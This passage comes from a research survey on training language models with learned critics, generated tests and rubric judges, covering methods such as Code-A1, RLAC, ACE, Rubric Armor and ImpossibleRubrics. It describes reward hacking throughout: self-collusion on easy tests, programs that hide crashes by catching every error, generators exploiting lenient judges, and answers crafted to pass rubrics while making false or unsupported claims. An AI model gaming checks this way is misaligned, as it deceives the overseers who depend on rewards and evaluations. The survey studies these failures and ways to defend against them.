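Here $v$ is the share of the critic's tests that are valid, $d$ measures how hard they are for the program, and $\alpha$ is a weight that Wang and colleagues set to 0.5. At first, $d$ is $1 - p_{\text{new}}$, where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of the new tests that the program passes. Once the system has a record of tests that earlier programs failed, $d$ becomes

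$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} + 1\right)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of the recorded tests that the program passes. Suppose a program passes 75% of the old tests and half of a new set, and four of the five new tests are valid. Then $d$ is 0.625 and the reward is about 0.71. A set of five valid tests that the program passes completely would earn about 0.69, so easy tests are only slightly worse for the critic.

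In the second version of $d$, $p_{\text{old}}$ can't change which set of tests scores highest, because GRPO compares sets written for the same program and $p_{\text{old}}$ is identical for all of them. As a side effect, however, this version halves the weight on difficulty. One more test that the program fails now adds 0.05 to the reward, and one more wrong prediction subtracts 0.1. Replacing an easy test with a hard one therefore raises the expected reward only if the critic has a better than even chance of predicting the hard test's output.

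Both parts of the reward matter. With $\alpha = 1$, the critic converged on trivial tests. With $\alpha = 0$, training became unstable, and the critic's score on a combined measure of test quality fell from 7.14 to 3.94.

Wang and colleagues call the record of failed tests the Mistake Book. It keeps a count for each test, which goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it. When the count reaches zero, the test is removed. The generator's reward is the average of its pass rates on old and new tests, so the generator loses reward if an old bug returns. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the average benchmark score of the smallest generator (1.5 billion parameters) from 56.95 to 55.78, but the critic's tests were almost as good without it.

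### Collusion between coder and tester

A simpler design would use one model to write both the programs and the tests. Wang and colleagues argue that such a model must not see its own program while writing tests, because training could then favour easy tests that the program is sure to pass. They call this self-collusion. Their reward formula shows how it could happen. Before any failures are on record, a program that passes a share $p$ of its tests earns $p$, and the tests earn $\tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$. If one model receives both rewards, the total is

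$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}v$$

The total is highest when every test is valid and the program passes all of them. With two models, the critic receives only its own reward, which falls as $p$ rises.

This argument assumes that training increases the total. GRPO would compare a set of tests only with other sets for the same program, so an easy set would still score below an equally valid hard one, even if the same model had written the program. Collusion would require the reward for passing to affect the choice of tests, for example through a single combined score. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often collusion happens. In their experiments, which they call self-play, the single model never sees the programs when it writes tests.

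### How well Code-A1 works

The next table shows the average score on three coding benchmarks for generators of three sizes. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 programs per problem, which makes each score more precise, but they don't report repeated training runs.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Dataset's tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
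| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 leads at every size, by 0.35 to 1.01 points over the dataset's tests. It also leads on each benchmark, except MBPP+ at the smallest size, where self-play did slightly better. Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from training on tests of any kind. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset's tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, which is a synthetic dataset according to its title. The results may therefore not show that Code-A1 can match tests written by people.

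Further experiments on the 1.5B model suggest that the approach works because the critic can read the program. When the critic could not see the program, the average fell from 56.95 to 55.00, below the 55.88 from self-play, where the tests are also written without seeing the program. Having two models therefore brought no benefit by itself. These results fit the earlier argument that a critic should see the output before choosing a check.

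Having the critic predict outputs did little to improve the generator. When the critic wrote only inputs and the known solution supplied the outputs, as in RLAC, the generator still averaged 56.59, but the critic became much worse at writing complete tests. A developer who wants better programs can probably leave the prediction out unless they also want a model that writes tests.

Wang and colleagues also trained a new generator using a fixed set of tests from the trained critic. It averaged 56.75, which is 0.20 below the full method, where the tests are updated during the generator's training. Most of the full method's advantage over the dataset's tests therefore seems to come from having better tests.

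To evaluate the critics, Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of the critics' tests that were correct and the percentage of planted bugs that the correct tests caught, then multiplied the two.

| Size | Method | Correct tests | Planted bugs caught | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Self-play | 23.39% | 28.91% | 6.76 |
| 1.5B | Code-A1 | 27.05% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
| 3B | Self-play | 29.64% | 50.92% | 15.09 |
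| 3B | Code-A1 | 30.86% | 49.56% | 15.29 |
| 7B | Self-play | 35.13% | 55.57% | 19.52 |
| 7B | Code-A1 | 37.15% | 53.14% | 19.74 |

Code-A1 has the higher product at every size, and its 3B critic also beats the untrained 7B model, which scored 14.72. But self-play caught more of the planted bugs at all three sizes. Code-A1 shows its critic each program to help it find bugs, but its advantage in the product comes from predicting outputs correctly.

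### Other ways to set up the contest

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test writer and makes its targets harder. It asks GPT-4o-mini for several solutions to a problem and looks for one that passes the test writer's current test but fails the human-written tests. That program becomes the next target. *ATGEN* samples ordinary attempts rather than asking for programs with hidden bugs, so that the test writer learns to find natural mistakes. Suitable programs are hard to find. They made up 17.1% of the training programs with up to 10 attempts per problem, and only 23.7% with up to 30.

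On 911 faulty programs, 36.99% of ATGen's tests stated the correct output and exposed the fault. The rate was 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier test writer from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) that learned from a fixed set of examples. But ATGen reached 34.02% when Li and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faulty programs. The harder targets added only about 27 successful tests out of 911, a gain that could be due to chance.

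Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between finding bugs and predicting outputs. When they rewarded a test writer separately for correct outputs and for inputs that make the program fail, 62.56% of its inputs would have exposed the fault if paired with the right output, but it predicted the right output only 44.67% of the time. When the reward for exposing a fault also required a correct output, output accuracy rose to 67.72%, but the share of inputs that could expose the fault fell to 47.53%. Under either reward, about 30% of the tests had both a correct output and an input that exposed the fault. RLAC avoids this trade-off because its reference solution supplies the output.

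RLAC's experiments include no randomly chosen tests, but UTGen's do. UTGen used Llama 3.1 8B to repair faulty programs with the help of different tests. On one set of programs, random tests led to more repairs than tests the model wrote when prompted to find a bug (62.0% against 56.3%). On a set with harder bugs, random tests led to far fewer (13.5% against 24.7%). These results fit the idea that aiming a test at the fault matters more when few inputs reveal it.

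UTRL is closer to Code-A1. It trains a test writer to catch a code generator's bugs and trains the generator to pass the tests. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1 and than a model trained on examples. This comparison doesn't show how much the code generator improved.

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses no expected outputs. One model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs per problem, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. A program fails an input if it crashes or runs out of time. Training favors test inputs that make some programs fail and others finish. The system discards any input that makes all 16 fail, since it probably breaks the problem's rules. This scheme rewards the test writer without a reference solution. Because the test writer is given only the problem, it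 can't tailor easy tests to a particular program.

ACE's inputs can't expose a program that finishes normally with a wrong answer, so the program that returned a triplet twice would pass all of them. A program could also hide its crashes by catching every error, which Huang and colleagues recognise as a form of reward hacking.

ACE raised the share of CodeContests problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt from 41.7% to 46.7%. But in a separate set of experiments on the same benchmark, Huang and colleagues report that the full method scored 34.8%, below the untrained model, and they don't explain the difference. In those experiments, replacing the trained test writer with random tests lowered the score to 30.7%. This supports training the test writer, but the size of ACE's overall gain is uncertain.

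### What depends on a trusted solution

Code-A1 and ATGen need a known correct solution for every training problem. RLAC has a model write its reference solutions, but still needs the dataset's tests to select them. ACE depends least on such data. Huang and colleagues say that it requires no ground-truth code, but it trains only on programs that pass at least 80% of the dataset's tests, which come with expected outputs. None of these four methods can therefore train on a problem that has neither a known solution nor reliable tests.

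As in the canvas example, a trusted solution can also add requirements that the task doesn't clearly contain. The triplet problem requires all unique triplets but doesn't specify their order. Code-A1 checks for an exact match with the reference solution's list, so a program that returned the right triplets in another order would fail. Training would then teach the generator to copy the reference solution's arbitrary order. Liang and colleagues suggest running tests on several different correct programs, which would reveal that this test is too strict.

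After training, the test writer can work without the known solution, but it then has to supply the expected outputs itself. Code-A1's 7B critic wrote correct tests only about 37% of the time on a benchmark of real-world functions. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the known solution with agreement among several generated programs, but that would fail whenever most of the programs make the same mistake.

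ATGen's test writer is more accurate, at 74% on its own benchmark. Li and colleagues used it to choose among several candidate programs without a reference solution. With ten tests per problem, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for human experts' tests. If 74% of tests are accurate, a correct program has only about a 5% chance of passing ten independent tests, because it fails every test that states a wrong output. Li and colleagues therefore pick the program that passes the most tests. With these tests, RLAC's rule that one failed check makes an output incorrect would reject nearly every correct program.

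## When the validator is itself a language model

Running a program can show that it returned the same triplet twice, and Wikipedia can show where Amina Wadud led a prayer. But neither method can settle whether a speaker in a video is being sarcastic, or whether medical advice is clear enough for a worried parent. Wu and colleagues define the validator as any external tool or process that can check an output against a criterion, so a developer can use a language model for such questions. The training loop stays the same, but the verdicts are now affected by the judging model's own tendencies.

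Training rewards the generator for exploiting those habits. If the judge tends to accept a confident tone as evidence, for example, the generator learns to sound confident. A judge without access to outside sources also adds no new information. If it is a copy of the generator, it checks a claim about Wadud's career using the same memory that produced the claim.

### RLAC on sentiment, humour and preferences

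In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran RLAC on four tasks whose answers no database or program can verify. IntentQA consists of questions about why a person in a video did something. MOSEI involves judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, and UR-FUNNY involves judging whether a clip contains a punchline. PrefEval tests whether a model's advice respects a preference the user revealed earlier in a long conversation. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, served as generator, critic and validator. Training alternated between the generator and the critic, while the validator stayed frozen.

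The generator gives an answer with a short justification. The critic quotes the exact words it objects to and restates them as a claim of at most 20 words. A frozen copy of the model then checks whether the claim repeats or directly paraphrases the quoted words. This check has the same purpose as Wu and colleagues' entailment test. It compares the claim only with the quoted words and does not use the video.

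If the claim passes, the validator decides whether the evidence (the video and transcript, or the conversation in PrefEval) supports it. Its input includes the claim but not the generator's answer. The prompt doesn't mention that a critic chose the claim, because Ong and colleagues expected this information to bias the validator towards rejection. A claim counts as a fault if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it.

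The table gives average scores over three training runs, except for the untrained model. In "direct judging", a frozen copy of the model decided whether each answer was correct, without a critic. "Fixed criteria" is the Rubrics as Rewards method, and RLCE is Ong and colleagues' method.

| Training | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
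| Direct judging | 57.33 | 67.35 | 60.44 | 46.73 |
| Fixed criteria | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLAC | 56.75 | 67.15 | 61.96 | 55.27 |
| RLCE | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |

RLAC improved on the untrained model in three of the four tasks. On the fourth, UR-FUNNY, it got two or three fewer of the 224 test clips right, which may be chance. Compared with fixed criteria, RLAC did better on IntentQA and MOSEI and worse on UR-FUNNY. The 1.18-point gap on PrefEval is small enough to come from variation between runs.

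The critic brought no visible benefit on IntentQA and MOSEI, where direct judging did slightly better than RLAC, but RLAC was 8.5 points ahead on PrefEval. One likely reason is that PrefEval's evidence is written down. The validator can find the sentence where a user said earlier that they dislike electric cars, for example, whereas a laugh in a video may signal amusement or politeness.

The reward also fits the video tasks poorly. The critic can object to any phrase in the justification, but the test scores only the answer. A generator can lose its reward for misdescribing a gesture even when it correctly labels a clip as humorous, or keep its reward with the wrong label if the critic attacks an accurate detail.

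Ong and colleagues built this version of RLAC as a baseline for their own method, so the scores are weaker evidence than an independent test would be. They tried to make it competitive by starting from the code attached to Wu and colleagues' conference submission and using labelled validation data to pick the best version of each trained model. But they replaced DPO with GRPO and trained the critic on 600 answers per round instead of 4,608, to keep the amount of computing comparable. They also trained RLAC on up to 32 frames per video but tested it on at most eight. They present the extra frames as an advantage, but the mismatch between training and testing may have hurt RLAC, and RLCE had no such mismatch.

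They give no accuracy figure for RLAC's validator, but their results for RLCE suggest that single verdicts from this model are unreliable. RLCE compares answers in pairs. For example, if "Nice job" in a clip could be praise or sarcasm, a frozen copy of the model writes tests that would favour one reading, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. A frozen copy also checks each test against the clip, and the answer with the most support earns the reward.

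With a single test, RLCE picked the right label for 54% of MOSEI examples and 56% of UR-FUNNY examples, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels. With twelve tests, those figures rose to 69% and 66%. RLAC's criteria are different from these tests, but the same model judged both, so RLAC's generator probably learned from very noisy verdicts. With a judge like this one, a developer has to go back to running several checks instead of one.

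### Blind spots that all three models share

Using one model in every role can also hide errors. Suppose the model wrongly associates Wadud with the University of Durham. The generator writes the claim and the critic finds nothing to question. Even if the critic objected, the judge would accept the claim, so the error would never reduce the reward.

Training can also spread such an error. If another biography correctly says that she taught at Virginia Commonwealth University, the critic may mark this as a fault, the judge may confirm it, and training then makes the correct version less likely. Ong and colleagues warn that their own method carries this risk, because rewards based on a model's own judgments can entrench its existing assumptions, and removing human annotators takes away a safeguard.

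Separating the roles does help with one weakness, which is that models often leave a mistake in their own answer but correct the same mistake in text from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that this gap averages 64.5% across models. Adding words that signal a correction reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge to fix the mistake. A critic reads the generator's answer as outside text, so this gap should affect it less, but it still can't correct a factual error when neither copy has learned the fact.

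Judges can also favour their own outputs when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on coding and instruction-following tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an output that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On medical conversations, this bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. In Ong and colleagues' setup, the validator sees a short claim instead of the whole answer, which may weaken the bias.

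A judge from another developer may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explained little of this trend.

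Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of a second judge. Suppose two judges each wrongly pass 10% of faulty outputs. If their errors are independent, both pass the same faulty output 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the figure is

$$0.1^2 + 0.25 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0325$$

or more than three times as high. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about this size when pairs of models judged the same claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove their common blind spot.

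The paper also describes a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. If two judges both accept a claim and its opposite, both must be wrong about one of them. A developer could run this test on a validator before training, but it would miss a consistent false belief, because a judge that accepts the claim about Durham and rejects its opposite does not contradict itself.

Some apparent blind spots arise because the judge lacks the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that missed a faulty answer when it was not given the three source passages, but flagged the answer once it had them. The paper concludes that how a judge is connected to the task matters more than the choice of judge. This favours giving a critic's validator documents rather than relying on its memory, which moves the system back towards Wu and colleagues' use of Wikipedia.

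### How a generator exploits a judge

In the experiment described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a generator with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. As training went on, the judge increasingly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models rejected. The rise was similar when they repeated the medical training with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models.

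With the weak judge, the generator's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the reward from the training judge kept rising. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the generator kept nearly all of its gain.

The two judges seemed much closer in accuracy before training. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B 4.8%, according to the panel's majority. On Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of agreement with medical experts, where 100 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2, about the same as the panel's members. Yet during training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how often it will give wrong credit during training.

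Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits and used language models to sort them by cause. A criterion might require an answer to state the maximum dose of a painkiller and warn about liver damage.

| Error | Share | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It gives the dose but no warning |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | It says to follow the label, and the judge assumes that this covers the dose |
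| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | It warns about side effects in general |

The most common error occurred even though the judges' prompt already included a clear instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing. The proportions of each kind of error hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, though the stronger judge made fewer errors overall. Language models both defined and sorted the errors, so these figures omit mistakes that the panel shares with both judges.

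A critic that proposes one requirement at a time largely avoids the problem of compound criteria, but not the other problems. For example, if the critic correctly objects that an answer fails to mention liver damage, a lenient judge may decide that a general warning is enough, and the faulty answer then receives the full reward.

### Searching for bad answers that pass

A critic takes an output and looks for a criterion that the output fails. The search can also run in reverse, holding the list of criteria $C(s)$ constant and looking for a poor output $a$ that satisfies all of them, meaning $R(s,a,c)=1$ for every $c$ in $C(s)$. Such an output reveals a gap in the criteria or in the judge.

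*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse search to repair rubrics before training starts. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

Each round of the method, RubricArmor, starts with an attack. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy the current rubric despite a serious defect, and it also identifies the defect. A second model grades the answer on every criterion. If the answer gets full marks, a third model checks whether the defect is present and substantially lowers the answer's quality.

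When an attack succeeds, another model rewrites the rubric, and the new version must give the bad answer a lower score. A reviewer also checks that the rewrite keeps the valid criteria and that each criterion tests a single requirement, includes the facts needed to judge it and doesn't repeat another. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted rewrite.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt gave the better answer a higher score in 70.11% of cases, counting ties as half. The repaired rubrics reached 77.09%, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

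Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them. Rubrics repaired this way did worse than the unrepaired ones on two of the nine sets. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize good answers. When the model wrote an answer to satisfy the rubric but did not try to make it bad, accuracy was 72.80%. Both variants also skipped the step that confirms a defect, so they don't separate the gain from the example answers from the gain from confirmation. The results support basing criteria on actual outputs, as a critic does.

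How much repair helps depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with the stronger GLM-5.1. Yang and colleagues also used the repaired rubrics as rewards to train three generators, and got the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For the smallest generator, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. GPT-4.1 judged these tests, so they too depend on a language model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake by the model that confirms defects can end up in the repaired rubric.

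### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse search to measure the problem. Its benchmark has 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, and an honest response has to say so. Each question comes with a certificate that lists the claims an answer may and may not make.

One question was about the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no prevention trials and doesn't establish this probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so a better judge would not have helped. The rubric itself treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect. Its criterion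 was easy to decide but invalid, because the task did not require it.

Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of the questions without seeing the certificates. Claude Opus 5 then wrote answers designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if Opus 5's answer broke the certificate's rules and scored at least as high as an honest answer. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

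On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited, as expected, since the same certificates decided what counted as a violation. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive answers to any question was exploited 64% of the time, and seven of the eleven models had higher rates. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker may learn from specific criteria which false claim to make. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates only to between 22% and 49%.

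These figures also depend on the model that checks answers against the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the same 45 attacking answers. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. All three had a written list of forbidden claims, so the range might be wider for judges that had to work out the rules themselves.

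Without a deliberate attacker, the rubrics did much better. For 18 of the hard questions, Qin and colleagues generated five ordinary answers each and picked the one with the highest rubric score. The chosen answer was honest on all 13 questions that had at least one honest answer. The other five questions had no honest answer to pick. Training falls between these two tests, because nobody instructs the generator to cheat, but it produces far more than five answers and learns from the ones that score well.

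### Stronger judges, narrower criteria and abstention

Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the best evidence, since it greatly reduced wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. But it takes more compute, and it can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong thing.

Adding different judges has limited benefit. Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the bias towards their own outputs but did not remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The general models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The results don't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the raters who supplied the correct scores.

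Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that a rubric is safe to train on. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of producing general rubrics and found that the rubrics on which judges agreed most were not the hardest to exploit. Judges applying a vague criterion such as "helpful and factual" can all give high scores to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period for a shop whose limit is 30 days.

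Rewriting the criteria reduced this problem. Roy and colleagues split compound criteria, stated what not to reward, and replaced abstract wording with observable conditions. The share of attacking answers that got a high score despite violating the criterion's purpose fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that precise wording has limits. Splitting criteria targets only the first of Mahmoud and colleagues' three types of error, which accounts for about a third of the errors.

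A developer can also update the criteria during training, as EvoRubrics does. Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the generator change together, feedback loops can form and the criteria can drift from their original purpose. If the same language model judges every version, it may not detect the drift.

A simpler option is to stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop that needs no judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the generator learns the rubric's requirements. In training with the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward gave no signal to stop. Stopping early limits the damage from a weak judge but doesn't improve its verdicts.

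The last option is to let the judge abstain. RLCE's validator can answer "unknown", and the method then leaves that test out of the total. If a critic proposes only one claim, there may be no other test to score, so the developer has to decide how to score an unknown verdict. Counting it as a fault, as Ong and colleagues' version of RLAC does with unsupported claims, penalizes reasonable inferences about sarcasm or intent, while counting it as a pass rewards vague answers.

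A compromise is to give the generator the average reward of its group, as Ong and colleagues do when the validator returns no usable verdict. An uncheckable answer then gets a higher reward than one with a confirmed fault and a lower reward than one that passes. The critic gets no reward in that case, which trains it to choose claims the validator can decide. It would then mostly ignore uncheckable claims, including the claim that Wadud is an influential figure in interfaith dialogue.

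## Learned criteria compared with human-written checklists

A critic rewarded only for checkable claims will ignore some of what matters most in an answer. In medicine, for example, good advice has to suit the person asking, which no one can check by looking it up. The usual remedy is for experts to write down what a good answer needs before any model answers.

HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, is a widely used collection of such checklists for 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote criteria for the conversations and gave each criterion a nonzero weight from −10 to +10 points. Positive points reward useful content, and negative points penalize errors and safety risks.

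*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang et al., 2026) reproduces a case in which the user asks what medication helps with symptoms, apparently those of a child with hand, foot and mouth disease. An answer gains points for suggesting acetaminophen or ibuprofen at a dose set by a doctor or pharmacist, and loses points if it leaves out warning signs such as dehydration.

A judge decides which criteria the answer meets. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the total points for those criteria divided by the sum of all the positive points. Suppose a rubric has two criteria for useful content, worth +8 and +5, and one for an error, worth −7. An answer that meets all three scores 6 out of 13, or 46%. In RLAC, the same error would reduce the reward to 0 if the critic found it.

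*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 physicians' criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with search results, or about 12 criteria per summary. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria, each for a specific conversation, and the rest came from a small shared set. About 70% described content to include and 30% content to avoid.

### Cost and authority

Writing checklists takes a lot of expert time. Tkachenko and colleagues note that one dataset can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 49,082 criteria for 3,364 training prompts. Every new prompt needs a new list, whereas a trained critic can read an answer to any prompt. But a critic also relies on human work. For example, RLAC's verdicts on biographies depend on Wikipedia articles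 written by volunteers.

Experts also give a checklist authority, because some criteria depend on professional judgment. Everyone agrees that every claim in a biography should be true, but a developer needs someone qualified to decide whether an answer about a feverish child should begin with a question about the child's age.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an unusually careful process for making such judgments, involving fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence, two settled disputes and two set the overall principles. Each criterion that stated a medical claim needed a traceable source and wording that matched the strength of the evidence. Physicians with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion took no part in the final decision on it.

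Even qualified people disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments in which physicians decided whether an answer met one of HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and their verdicts differed in 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for more information.

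Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Disagreement was more common when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. The physicians were applying criteria that others had already chosen, and they might have disagreed more about which criteria to write.

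A criterion that is right in one country can be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, changing emergency numbers, drug names and blood-pressure guidelines, among other things. In one case, if they had only replaced the name of a foreign cough syrup with a Japanese one, the criterion would have penalized a correct statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

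They then graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation. The two versions ranked the models similarly, but verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria that the adaptation changed. Grading the same answers twice changed only 7.3% of verdicts. A stable ranking may be enough for comparing models, but in training, wrong verdicts on individual criteria feed directly into the reward.

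Expert criteria can also be flawed. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry section of one benchmark because its expert rubrics contained vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. They also found that the human-written example answers in HealthBench did not score highly on its criteria, so the checklists may require more than an expert would normally write.

### Errors that nobody listed

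A physician writes a checklist without seeing the answers it will be used on, and so can anticipate common mistakes but not an invented side effect. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting known errors into answers to 500 HealthBench questions and leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The existing criteria could miss clinically important errors, particularly unforeseeable ones.

The researchers tried adding targeted criteria and giving the grader retrieved documents. Both approaches seemed to catch errors that the original rubrics had missed, but they also flagged the answers without inserted errors. Some of those answers may have contained other mistakes, so the number of false alarms is unclear.

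A critic has an advantage over a human-written checklist because it reads the answer before proposing criteria. A checklist for a biography of Amina Wadud could require every teaching post to be correct, but the judge would have to find the false one.

A fixed checklist can also become less useful as the generator improves. Suppose GRPO compares four answers to each prompt. If each answer has a 50% chance of meeting a criterion, the four will differ on it 87.5% of the time. At 95%, they will differ only 19% of the time, so the criterion will rarely affect training. A critic that is still learning can move on to other faults. A fixed list can fall behind medical knowledge unless someone revises it whenever a guideline changes.

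### Checklists written by models

A checklist takes the least work to produce when a model writes it from the question alone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checklists work on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For each question, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Language models then judged the pairs with no criteria, with their own criteria, or with the human ones. The table shows how often four of the seven judges picked the better answer.

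| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human-written criteria than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. This selection also explains how some judges did worse than chance.

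Using more compute to sample eight times as many model-written rubrics did not close the gap with human-written ones, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human-written criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own.

One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written criteria covered the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% scored better. On safety questions, judges were right at most 39% of the time with model-written criteria and at least 88% of the time with human-written criteria, which stated when a model should refuse.

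Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human-written ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because the annotators listed only essential conditions, so a valid but minor requirement would also count as unmatched.

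These results don't apply directly to RLAC's critic, whose input would have included the answer with the assumed 3%. But the critic would still have to treat making up an interest rate as worse than asking for it.

Tkachenko and colleagues' more elaborate pipeline also falls well short of experts. After two rounds of refinement, the pipeline's rankings of answers had an average correlation of 0.428 with those from expert rubrics, and 0.388 on HealthBench. Such rubrics can still be useful for training. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria after training on them.

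### How EvoRubrics trains a criterion writer

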